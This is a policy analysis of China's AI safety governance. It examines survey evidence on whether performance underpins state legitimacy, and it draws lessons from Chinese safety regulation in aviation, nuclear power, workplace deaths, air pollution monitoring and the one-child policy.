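| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | TC260 and partners, under CAC guidance | None; regulators can use it as a yardstick | No pass mark in its principles; officials describe self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks |
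| Draft classification and grading standard (July 2026) | TC260 | None yet; probably a recommended standard once final | Judgement of likelihood and severity on five levels |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Policy document without penalties of its own | Left to later standards |
| Agent-safety standard | State standards bodies, still drafting | Binding once in force | Not yet published |
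| AI legislation (plans of 3 November 2026) | NDRC | None until enacted | Not yet specified; developers would disclose hazards and incidents |
| Guide to levels L1 to L5 for AI assistants (June 2026) | Xinhua's website, CAICT and others | Voluntary | Document reviews, configuration checks and penetration tests |
| Self-discipline pact on agents (4 November 2026) | CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and others | Voluntary | Signatories' own assessment and monitoring |
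| Red and yellow lines (July 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary | Tests of dangerous capabilities and behaviour |
| Company safety commitments (December 2024) | 17 companies in an industry alliance | Voluntary | Companies' own testing |

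## Do people in China accept state authority because it delivers results?

People in China accept state authority partly because it delivers results. Better public services have been associated with greater satisfaction with government, especially local government. Support for the central government, which sets AI policy, is higher but varies less with results. Fear and politeness also lead people to overstate their approval when asked, though researchers disagree about how much.

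The sociological claim is that the state's results lead people to think it is entitled to decide. Most surveys instead measure whether people trust the government or are satisfied with it. A tenant can be satisfied with her landlord's repairs without believing that he has the right to choose her job. In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton drew a similar distinction between specific support, which is satisfaction with what the authorities are doing, and diffuse support, which is an attachment to the political system that survives disappointment. Legitimacy is closer to diffuse support, but questions about satisfaction mostly measure specific support.

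### The Harvard surveys

The longest independent series comes from Harvard's Ash Center, which had a Chinese polling company interview more than 31,000 people face to face in eight waves between 2003 and 2016. Respondents rated four levels of government from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020), in *Understanding CCP Resilience*, report these shares of fairly or very satisfied respondents, in percent:

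| Level of government | 2003 | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 70.2 |

Satisfaction with township governments rose by almost 27 percentage points, while satisfaction with the central government, which had little room to rise, increased by 7. But the share of respondents who were *very* satisfied with the central government fell from 45.0 percent in 2009 to 31.6 percent in 2016. Official economic growth slowed from about 14 percent in 2007 to under 7 percent in 2016 while overall satisfaction stayed high, so growth alone cannot explain these answers.

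Welfare explains more of the rise in satisfaction. The share of villagers with none of the six kinds of insurance and welfare covered by the survey fell from 58.3 percent in 2005 to 13.2 percent in 2011. Satisfaction rose faster among poorer people and people in inland regions, whom the welfare reforms were meant to help. Among rural residents, the average rating of township government rose by 0.76 points for those on low incomes and by 0.42 for those on high incomes. These differences largely disappeared once Cunningham and colleagues accounted for local welfare spending, roads and the income gap between town and country. This is good evidence that services affect satisfaction, although places that spend more on schools and clinics may also be better run in ways the survey did not measure.

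The surveys also recorded a drop in the share of respondents who considered local officials clean, from 42.7 percent in 2009 to 35.4 percent in 2011. The share then rose to 65.3 percent in 2016, after Xi's anti-corruption campaign. The 2011 interviews took place during a run of corruption scandals, two months after a fatal train crash near Wenzhou caused an outcry online. Satisfaction with the central government fell by only four points between 2009 and 2011.

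A separate survey in June 2016 compared people's opinions of their local air with the pollution measured in their city that day. Respondents judged the air fairly accurately, and those who thought it was bad gave local government lower marks for handling the environment. Each one-point drop in their ten-point rating of the air lowered those marks by only 0.08 points on the four-point scale. Two-thirds said they would consider joining a protest about air pollution, but their willingness depended on whether they thought pollution had harmed their own or their family's health, not directly on the measured air quality. Citizens cannot check catastrophic AI risk or feel its effects in this way, so they may put little pressure on a regulator whose limit is too loose.

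### Tracing support to particular policies

Satisfaction can rise for many reasons at once, so some researchers have studied single policies. China abolished fees for compulsory schooling in the 2000s. Using two waves of national surveys, Lü (2014), in *Social Policy and Regime Legitimacy*, found that people who knew about the change trusted the central government more, but did not trust local governments more. He attributes the difference to local governments running the schools and state media giving the credit to the centre. Knowing about the policy, rather than benefiting from it, also led people to expect the government to pay for more of their children's education. Lü therefore doubts that social policies can sustain support for long.

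*Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China* (Dickson, Landry and colleagues, 2016) compared cities with better and worse public services. Support for the regime was higher where services were better, and the effect was larger for local government than for the centre. Lü's results, which seem to contradict these, come from a study that measured something different. Lü examined a national reform that people heard about from state media, whereas Dickson and colleagues examined services that vary between cities, for which residents can reasonably credit local officials.

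Like the school-fee reform, a limit on dangerous AI would be national, and most people would learn of it from the news. If trust comes from awareness of a policy, trust in AI regulators could rise after a well-publicised announcement even if the limit made no one safer. People would then accept the regulators' authority because of reported results, and the state largely controls the reporting.

### How a list experiment hides an answer

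These studies rely on people answering sincerely. In a country that punishes dissent, some respondents may claim more support than they feel, and a list experiment lets them avoid doing so. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) used one in an online survey of 1,602 people between April and June 2018.

1. The researchers divided respondents into groups at random.
2. The control group saw a list of four items: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Each person reported how many of these they trusted, but not which ones.
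3. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added, and again reported only a number.
4. The researchers subtracted the control group's average from the other group's average.

Because chance decided who saw which list, the groups should trust the four ordinary items about equally. Any difference between the averages should therefore come from the added item:

*share who trust the central government = average with the item − average without it*.

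For example, if the averages were 2.8 and 2.1, the estimate would be 0.7, or 70 percent. A respondent who answers "three" does not reveal their view of the central government, since the three could be neighbours, colleagues and the police.

The protection fails when a respondent's count includes none or all of the items. Answering "zero" to the longer list reveals distrust of the government, so a frightened respondent might say "one" instead. Researchers therefore try to choose ordinary items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them. For example, few respondents are likely to trust both drug users and the police.

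Privacy also makes the estimate less precise. If each group has 1,000 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If the same 2,000 people answered a direct question and 70 percent said yes, the margin would be about 2 points.

### How much support do people overstate?

In Nicholson and Huang's study, 90.4 percent of respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly, compared with 76.7 percent in the list experiment. For local government, the figures were 72.3 and 67 percent. The margin of error on the 67 percent estimate included values below 50 percent, so the small local gap could be due to chance.

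*Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, found larger gaps. They asked Chinese internet users four common questions about regime support, both directly and through list experiments, and the direct answers were 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more favourable. Their respondents were younger, richer, more educated and more urban than the population, so the result may not hold for everyone.

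Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried to measure how much people hide their opposition in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). They ran online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020, with quotas for age, gender, income and province based on the 2010 census. Asked directly in June, 94 percent supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 percent thought the government worked for the people, and 86 percent thought China's system of government was best for the country. In list experiments, which conceal each person's answer, support fell to between 65 and 70 percent for Xi, roughly 65 percent for the government and just over 50 percent for the system. The paper gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion.

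Their most persuasive evidence of fear comes from ethnic minorities, whom the state represses more heavily than the Han majority. When asked directly, minority respondents were more likely than Han respondents to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments they were about 20 points less likely to do so. This reversal is hard to explain unless many of them were hiding their views.

The table compares these studies with two others. Wenfang Tang found the smallest gap, and Li, Shi and Zhu found one of the largest.

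| Study | Sample | Subject | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2016) | Face to face, nationally representative, 2012–13 | Central government | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) | Online | National leaders or central government | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) | Online, younger and richer than average | Four questions on regime support | 24.5 to 26.5 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Central government | 13.7 |
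| Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) | Online with census quotas, 2020 | Xi, the government and the system | 25.5 or 28.5 on average |

Carter and her co-authors think Tang's result is too low. An interviewer was in the room, and some respondents in such surveys count on their fingers. Some of Tang's ordinary items, such as attending a sports match every week, were also easy to check.

The larger gaps may be too high because people may miscount when reading a longer list. If they tend to leave items out, the estimate falls even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose 80 percent trust the government, but the extra item makes people undercount by an average of 0.1. The experiment will then report 70 percent, and a researcher may mistake the missing ten points for fear. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who had used list experiments to study Vladimir Putin's popularity, later warned that this kind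 of error makes such estimates hard to interpret in authoritarian countries. The answer options may also inflate the gaps. Carter and her co-authors let people "somewhat agree" with the direct statements, and a lukewarm supporter who chose that option might leave the same statement out of a count.

They describe their figures as an upper bound on support, because people who fear online surveillance may hide their views even in a list experiment. The figures are an upper bound only if fear distorts the count more than careless counting does, and their data cannot show whether it does. Together, the studies show that the usual figure of 90 percent or more is too high, but that at least half of Chinese citizens probably support the central government.

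### Other reasons for support

In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2023), Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who grew up in communist Poland, argues that his colleagues' mathematical models explain the survival of such regimes mainly by repression, censorship and propaganda. He says they neglect the possibility that many people support a regime because it gives them things they value. This is a good reason not to treat every favourable survey answer as fear or deception. But it doesn't show how common sincere support is in China or what causes it, and even sincere support may have little to do with results.

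Fear is the obvious alternative explanation. Bruce Dickson told The Diplomat (2016) that people's fear of retaliation was only weakly correlated with their support for the regime. But he measured fear by asking people about it, and frightened people may not admit it. In the June 2020 survey, only 8 percent of those who said they would not protest gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, the estimated share of people held back by fear was nearly 40 percent. Fear therefore keeps many people from acting against the government, including some who may also approve of its record.

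Politeness and deference also lead some people to overstate their trust in the government. Nicholson and Huang measured how much each respondent adjusts their behaviour to impress others. The respondents who do this the most overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that criticising it breaks a social norm. Nicholson and Huang still think people overstate their trust mainly out of fear.

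Nationalism is harder to separate from results. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* found strong nationalist feeling that matched the leadership's message, and only 11 percent wanted China to play no leading role in the world. A citizen proud of China's power may credit the party for it. She may also support the party simply because it speaks for the nation, and would then stay loyal through a recession. AI could strengthen both motives, since people may admire a powerful Chinese model as an achievement and resent a limit that seems to help American competitors.

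Differences by education are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the list experiments of 2020, university graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive than people who had only completed early middle school. Carter and her co-authors suggest that political education may have worked, or that graduates have done well in a job market that favours them. The gap could therefore reflect either ideology or results.

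### From results to legality

In *Xi's Law-and-Order Strategy* (2023), the legal scholar Taisu Zhang argues that the leadership is relying less on results. Slower growth has weakened the party's old claim to rule, he writes, and it is turning to legality as a new one. Legality here means that officials act through published law and enforce it consistently, though courts still cannot overrule the party's leaders. In Dingxin Zhao's terms, the party would be adding procedural legitimacy to performance legitimacy, but without elections.

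If Zhang is right, the form of an AI risk line matters as much as the issuing state's record. A statute or mandatory standard would benefit from respect for law much more than TC260's non-binding frameworks would, however expert the frameworks' drafters are.

Zhang's argument is mainly about what the leadership is trying to do, and citizens may not respond as it hopes. In March 2018 China's legislature amended the constitution to remove the two-term limit on the presidency, with only two votes against. In a survey Nicholson and Huang ran soon afterwards, 59.6 percent of those who took a side said directly that they supported the change. The list experiment put support 22.6 points lower, at about 37 percent, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a majority. The amendment had followed the legal procedure and most respondents trusted the central government, yet the experiment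 did not show clear majority support. People who generally trust the state can still object to a particular decision, and they might object to an AI limit too.

### What happened when zero-COVID ended

If support depends on results, it should fall when results turn bad. The pandemic offers a rough test, because the government's performance looked good in 2020 and much worse by the end of 2022.

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Breakthrough Research Shows Growing Public Satisfaction with Chinese Government* reports that trust in the government surged between February and May 2020, after China had controlled its first outbreaks. Trust in government also rose in Canada, so part of the increase may have been the rally that often follows a national emergency. Carter and her co-authors ran both their surveys later that year, so they found widespread hidden doubts at a time when China's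 results compared well with most other countries'.

By late 2022, the public was losing patience with repeated lockdowns. A deadly apartment fire in Urumqi that November set off protests in several cities, and on 7 December the government dropped most of its controls with little preparation. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months.

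Reported trust in China's government fell only slightly, from 89 percent in November 2022 to 85 percent a year later. These figures come from the public relations firm Edelman, which polls people online and asks them directly. People may have blamed the virus or local officials, welcomed the end of lockdowns enough to forgive the deaths, or kept their anger to themselves. Only repeated list experiments could have distinguished forgiveness from hidden anger.

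The protests are better evidence that results matter, because people took risks to demand a change of policy. The government then changed course quickly, much as Yang and Zhao would predict of a state that depends on performance, but it had no good plan for what followed.

Economic results have also worsened. Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte (2025), in *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, found that the share of people who said their family was better off than five years earlier fell from about 77 percent in 2014 to 39 percent in 2023. If reported trust depended closely on household income, trust should have fallen much further than Edelman's figures suggest. But people may judge the country differently from their own household. Dong, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*, found in a survey from April to June 2025 that people were generally confident in the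 economy despite the property slump and weak consumer spending.

### Public opinion on AI regulation

Researchers can still run political surveys in China, although the climate for them has tightened under Xi, according to China Leadership Monitor. Polls about AI tend to measure attitudes toward the technology itself. In an Edelman poll from late 2025, 87 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. This result doesn't measure trust in the CAC, and people who expect AI to improve their lives may be less willing to accept a limit that delays it.

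A small online survey in 2023 by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing came closer to the subject. More than 90 percent of respondents supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large AI models. But almost anyone can agree to safety when the question doesn't involve giving something up for it. The question also didn't cover who should decide how much risk is acceptable, or why that body should have the authority.

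A survey experiment could test the claim properly. Researchers would describe the same limit to everyone, such as a ban on releasing any model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, and say that it will delay useful medical software by a year. One group would also read about the state's record on growth and public safety, a second about the drafters' expertise, and a third that the limit has the force of law. A control group would read no reason for accepting the limit. Everyone would be asked whether officials are entitled to impose it. Because some people might be afraid to object, the survey would include a list version of the question, which asks only how many statements a person agrees with. If acceptance were 60 percent in the control group and 70 percent in the group that read about the state's record, mentioning results would have added ten percentage points. The other groups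 would show whether mentioning expertise or legal force adds more.

Such an experiment would measure what citizens believe, but their belief would not give officials a moral right to decide. It also would not show what AI companies accept. Jie Chen and Bruce Dickson surveyed Chinese private entrepreneurs in the 2000s and found broad support for the regime, but most of them ran ordinary businesses and were not being asked to stop developing their main product. A company that registers its model with the CAC may accept the regulator's authority or may simply want to stay in business. People abroad are much more sceptical. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 27 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 53 percent for the European Union.

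## How has results-based authority handled safety limits in other fields?

The Chinese state has made flying much safer, reduced air pollution and slowed its nuclear programme after an accident in another country. But where officials' promotions depended on figures they reported themselves, many of the figures were false. Reporting improved mainly when someone the officials did not control could measure the same results. The government also kept a strict limit on births for more than twenty years after the birth rate had fallen below the level that keeps a population stable.

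### Civil aviation

Flying in China was dangerous in the early 1990s. Three crashes between July 1992 and June 1994 killed about 400 people. Safety then improved over many years under the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which regulates airlines and investigates their accidents. After a regional jet crashed at Yichun in August 2010, killing 44 people, Chinese airlines went more than eleven years without another fatal crash.

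The CAAC's limits include detailed operating rules, such as how long a pilot may work, and a numerical goal for the whole industry. For 2016 to 2020, the goal was fewer than 0.15 major accidents per million flight hours. Chinese airlines flew about ten million hours a year, so the goal allowed one or two such accidents annually, but none happened. An airliner crash is hard to hide, so this record is more trustworthy than most official statistics.

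Foreign institutions deserve part of the credit. The CAAC modelled many of its rules on American ones, and US officials and Boeing helped train its staff, as the journalist James Fallows describes in *China Airborne* (2012). Chinese airlines mostly flew aircraft that American or European regulators had certified, and the UN's aviation agency audited the CAAC's oversight. From the late 1990s the CAAC also made airlines review recorder data from routine flights. The regulator could then learn from thousands of small errors, such as approaches that were too fast or too steep, without waiting for a crash.

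By 2019 the CAAC was willing to act before its American counterpart. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, one day after the model's second fatal crash in five months and two days before the US regulator did. Trade tensions with Washington may have made the decision easier, but it was the right one, because investigators linked both crashes to the same flight-control software.

The CAAC handled its own next disaster much less well. On 21 March 2022, China Eastern flight MU5735, a Boeing 737-800, dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. International guidelines call for a first report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, or else a statement on each anniversary, according to AsiaOne's *4 years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers*. In updates only a few paragraphs long, the CAAC said investigators had found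 no fault in the aircraft before take-off and no problem with the weather or the crew's licences and rest. It published the last update in March 2024.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from the United States. Because Boeing built the aircraft, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped read its recorders, and it released its findings on 1 May 2026 under a freedom of information law. According to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*, the switches that control fuel to the engines moved to "cutoff" at cruising altitude, which a former Australian investigator said looked deliberate. Another expert, cited in sofokleous10.gr's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026), cautioned that the data don't prove intent or show who acted. The cockpit audio might help settle both questions, but the NTSB gave the files to the CAAC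 and kept no copies.

By early May 2026 China had still issued no final report on the China Eastern 737 crash, reportedly for national security reasons. *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, adds that officials refused requests for information because disclosure could endanger national security or social stability. India faced a similar question after an Air India crash in June 2025, and its investigators disclosed the movement of the fuel switches in a preliminary report a month later. They had not published a final report by May 2026 either, but airlines elsewhere knew which possibilities to consider.

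One crash does not undo the CAAC's safety record. But the investigation shows that a regulator that is good at preventing accidents can still be bad at explaining them, perhaps because an explanation would embarrass the state. If a pilot did cut the fuel, airlines everywhere could use the lessons about crew screening and cockpit rules.

### Nuclear power

China had 13 reactors in operation and about twice as many under construction when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Five days later the State Council suspended approvals of new plants and ordered inspections of all plants in operation or under construction. The State Council's research office had warned in January that the programme was growing too fast for the safety regulator and suppliers, but the warning did not stop approvals.

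The inspections took about nine months. In June 2012 the National Nuclear Safety Administration, the regulator, issued new technical requirements for flood protection, mobile pumps and generators, hydrogen control and spent fuel monitoring. A government safety plan that October set two limits for new reactors. The yearly probability of severe core damage had to be below 1 in 100,000 for each reactor, and the probability of a large release of radioactive material had to be below 1 in 1,000,000.

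Each of these figures is an openly stated value for the tolerated risk, *T*. They match goals that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already proposed for new plants, so China did not have to invent its tolerance for nuclear risk.

Nobody can check such a limit by waiting for accidents. If a country has 100 reactors that just meet the first limit, the expected number of core-damage accidents is

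*100 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000 per year*,

or one in a thousand years on average. Engineers instead break an accident into steps, such as losing outside power, failing to start a backup generator and failing to restore cooling. They estimate the probability of each step from tests and operating experience, then combine them. The result can be badly wrong if one event, such as a flood, disables several safeguards at once, as happened at Fukushima. Still, another team can examine each step and dispute it.

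Construction resumed in late 2012. The government approved eight reactors in 2015 and none from 2016 to 2018, though slower growth in electricity demand and delays to new reactor designs also contributed to the gap. From 2022 to 2025 it approved at least ten a year, all on coastal sites.

Before Fukushima, developers had begun preparing sites for inland nuclear plants in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. The 2012 plans ruled out inland projects until 2015, and the government had still approved none by 2025. Supporters point out that the United States and France run many reactors on rivers. Opponents, including the physicist He Zuoxiu, worried about droughts and contaminating rivers that supply millions of people. The two sides could agree on the probability of an accident and still disagree about building the plants, because an accident on the Yangtze might harm many more people than one on the coast.

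Local opponents also challenged the evidence. Pengze, the site in Jiangxi, lies across the Yangtze from Wangjiang county in Anhui. In 2011 four retired Wangjiang officials argued that the developer's assessment understated the nearby population and misrepresented public opinion. The county government then asked for the project to stop. The officials could make this challenge because they knew the area and had some political standing, and the county had its own reason to support them.

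Outsiders have some access to China's nuclear industry through IAEA reviews and foreign suppliers. In June 2021 CNN reported that the French company Framatome, which helped design the Taishan plant, had warned the US government of a leak there and claimed that the Chinese regulator was raising radiation limits to keep the plant running. The regulator denied raising any limit on radiation outside the plant. It said that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, and that it had approved a limit on gas in the reactor's cooling water. The operator shut the reactor down for repairs at the end of July. The public learned about the damage because a foreign supplier had sought help outside China, and the regulator gave its account only afterwards.

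The nuclear case is the best evidence that the Chinese state can tighten a limit on catastrophic risk before a disaster at home. The state accepted years of delay in an industry it wanted to expand. But it needed a visible disaster abroad before it acted, and a catastrophic AI accident might spread beyond one country before others could respond to the warning.

### Workplace deaths

Aviation and nuclear power have relatively few operators, so a specialist national regulator can watch them closely. For most other hazards, Beijing depends on provinces and cities to enforce its rules. It sets numerical targets and considers them when promoting officials, who therefore compete with colleagues elsewhere on growth, public order and safety. This motivates officials to produce results, but it also gives them a reason to falsify figures that higher offices cannot verify.

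In 2004, after years of deaths in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, China applied this system to fatal accidents. The central government gave each province "death ceilings", which were yearly maximums for deaths in categories such as coal mining, road traffic and fires (*Staying beneath the death ceiling*, American Economic Association, 2017). Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. Provincial governments reported the deaths that counted against their own ceilings.

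Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings and looked for a break where the two numbers were equal. Safety campaigns might bring many provinces close to their ceilings, but accidents are partly random, so honest counts should fall just above the ceiling about as often as just below it.

Suppose a province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths manages its risks so that it expects exactly 1,000. If deaths occur independently, the yearly count will vary with a standard deviation of about

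*√1,000 ≈ 32*.

The province then has about a 12 percent chance of recording 991 to 1,000 deaths, and almost the same chance of recording 1,001 to 1,010. Accidents often kill several people at once, which makes the count vary even more. If many provinces report totals just below the ceiling and very few just above it, luck and ordinary safety work are unlikely to be the reason.

Fisman and Wang found a sharp drop in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category. Their test cannot show what officials did in each case. Officials might have hidden a body, moved a death into another category or delayed recording it until January. A province close to its ceiling in December might also shut its mines for the rest of the year, which would save lives, but a shutdown cannot control the final count precisely enough to explain the sharp drop.

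The ceilings probably also saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, perhaps because those officials were closer to the mines and factories. According to official figures, deaths in coal mines fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to 225 in 2020, while the government closed thousands of small, dangerous mines. Some deaths may still go unreported, but underreporting is unlikely to explain most of such a large decline over so many years.

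China's official figures for road deaths are more doubtful. The World Health Organization estimated that about 256,000 people died on Chinese roads in 2016, while the government reported about 58,000. The two sources count deaths for different lengths of time after a crash, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The WHO used death registration data, which do not depend on the traffic police, so its estimate could include deaths the police missed.

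Safety targets can also counter the influence of personal connections. An earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), found higher worker death rates at Chinese companies whose senior managers included a former top official. It suggests that connections helped these companies avoid costly safety measures. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators' promotions depended on meeting safety targets. Promotion incentives can therefore make inspectors more willing to confront well-connected companies, even though they also tempt officials to falsify results.

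### Air quality

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for major cities in 2000. The index ran from 0 to 500, and the government called any day with a score of 100 or less a "blue-sky day". From 2003 a city needed 80 percent blue-sky days in a year to qualify for a national "model city" award, and from 2007 85 percent, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a study of 37 large cities by the economist Yuyu Chen and colleagues.

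Blue-sky days also counted in the central government's annual environmental ranking of cities. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for 2006 to 2010. A city where *p* percent of days were blue-sky days received

*20 × (p − 30) / 55*

points for air quality, with a maximum of 20 at 85 percent and a minimum of zero at 30 percent. One extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. A city gained nothing by reducing its index from 180 to 120, but it gained a whole day by reporting 100 instead of 101.

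Steven Andrews, an outside environmental consultant, made the first public challenge to the figures in 2008, when he pointed out that a suspicious number of Beijing's readings fell just below the cut-off. Boyd and Meng's *Battle of the blue skies* describes how his research became central to a public debate about the city's smog.

Ghanem and Zhang then tested the official data more thoroughly, using confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, which caused about 74 percent of the days that missed the standard. They used concentrations rather than the published index because the index formula can itself create a break at 100 for some pollutants, even if every city reports honestly.

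Their method was to estimate how common readings were just below the cut-off (*f−*) and just above it (*f+*), and then to calculate

*θ = ln f+ − ln f−*.

If no one has falsified the readings, θ should be close to zero. If readings just below the cut-off are twice as common as readings just above it, θ is ln(1/2), or about −0.69. A city that closes factories for a week may push many readings below the cut-off, but changes in the weather will still spread the readings smoothly across it.

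The test flagged 61 of 111 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. At the 5 percent significance level, it would have flagged about six by chance alone. Ghanem and Zhang found no comparable evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day, so officials had little to gain by changing those figures. Suspicious PM10 readings were also more common on clear days with little wind, when a slightly low figure would not look wrong to outsiders.

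The rules required only 12 hours of valid measurements to calculate a day's average for particles, so a city could lower its average without inventing numbers by discarding its worst hours and blaming faulty equipment. The test for manipulation looks for a break in the data, so it would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing officials manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the reported blue-sky days each year, or about 208 days over the decade.

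During its "war on pollution", which began in 2013, China's central government installed monitors that sent their readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues compared readings from just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, 2022). The switch would not have changed the air itself, but reported PM10 rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had understated pollution by about 26 percent (1 − 1/1.35). Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false readings had kept people from protecting themselves.

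Automation made the figures more accurate but did not remove the incentive to manipulate them. Officials could still focus their cleanup near the monitors. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found from satellite data that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. Officials also tampered with the readings by stuffing cotton gauze into monitors in Xi'an and spraying water near sensors elsewhere. Researchers who compared local readings taken after automation with those from US diplomatic posts found that stations in four of five cities reported lower levels than the US posts when the air was bad.

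In 2016 the central government took nearly 1,500 monitoring stations away from local environmental bureaus and hired six private companies to run them. Each company covered cities in several provinces, and the central government paid it directly. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other contracts to the company that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

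After these contracts, pollution readings from the monitors fell, but satellite readings did not change. Environmental penalties for companies within 15 kilometres of a monitor also fell. Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in cities that awarded such contracts, collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement due to the reform.

The economist Lin Yang (2026) questioned parts of this interpretation in discussion slides on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. A city may hire the company that runs its national monitors simply because the company is nearby and already knows the equipment. The satellite readings cover areas about 10 kilometres wide, so they could miss a real improvement around a monitor. Yang also argues that the reform made manipulation more expensive, since a city now had to give away a contract to get what its own staff could once do for free.

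These objections cast more doubt on the estimate of the damage than on the finding that cities could influence their monitors. The link with leaders' promotion prospects is hard to explain by convenience alone. Yang's slides also describe tampering in the city of Linfen in 2018 that lowered readings by 30 to 50 percent. Police detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the company running the monitors, and the bureau's former director received a two-year prison sentence. Beijing evidently wanted accurate readings, but hiring a private company to run the monitors did not guarantee them.

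The Chinese state made the air much cleaner between 2013 and 2021, although some of its officials exaggerated the improvement during those years. Fine-particle pollution fell by about 40 percent over the period, according to satellite-based estimates from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index.

### Population

China's population policy shows how experts can shape a limit when few people can check their work. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh focuses on Song Jian, a missile scientist who specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state. On a visit to Europe in 1978, he learned that researchers were applying similar methods to population. He and his colleagues built a model of China's population and presented it to political leaders.

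The model started with the number of people at each age. For every future year, it subtracted expected deaths and added expected births, which depended on the number of women and the average number of children they had. Song's group treated that average as something the government could set, much as an engineer sets the thrust of a rocket. They calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if the average stayed at three children per woman. They considered 650 to 700 million a desirable population for the next century, and only a period of one-child families could bring China close to that level.

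The arithmetic was largely correct, but the projection of 4 billion assumed that fertility would stop falling. Fertility had already dropped from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. The desirable population looked scientific but depended on contestable assumptions about food, water and living standards. The model also could not account for the harm of making families comply.

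Greenhalgh argues that critics struggled to challenge these choices because they lacked computers and prestige. Mao's government had suppressed much of Chinese social science, while military scientists kept their funding and political protection. Demographers working with hand calculators could not reproduce Song's projections. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial party school, warned about the social costs of a one-child rule and proposed letting couples have two children several years apart. In September 1980 the party's Central Committee published an open letter that asked its members to have only one child and said a different policy might be possible in thirty years.

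Other scholars think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. Liang himself has argued that senior leaders already favoured a one-child rule in 1979, before the projections reached them. If so, the mathematics mainly helped leaders justify a decision they had already made. That would weaken the claim that experts set the limit but show that leaders can use expert authority to make a political decision harder to oppose.

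The policy caused enormous harm. Officials carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them by force. The government relaxed the rule for many rural families in 1984, often allowing a second child if the first was a girl. Many parents still aborted female fetuses, and by the mid-2000s almost 120 boys were being born for every 100 girls.

The government measured success by the number of births it had prevented, and often claimed 400 million. In a 2013 article, the demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu rejected this figure. It relied on the assumption that fertility would have continued along its earlier path without birth control policies, although fertility had fallen steeply before 1980 and also fell in countries without a one-child rule. No census could check the figure, because it depended entirely on a guess about how many births would have happened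 without the policies.

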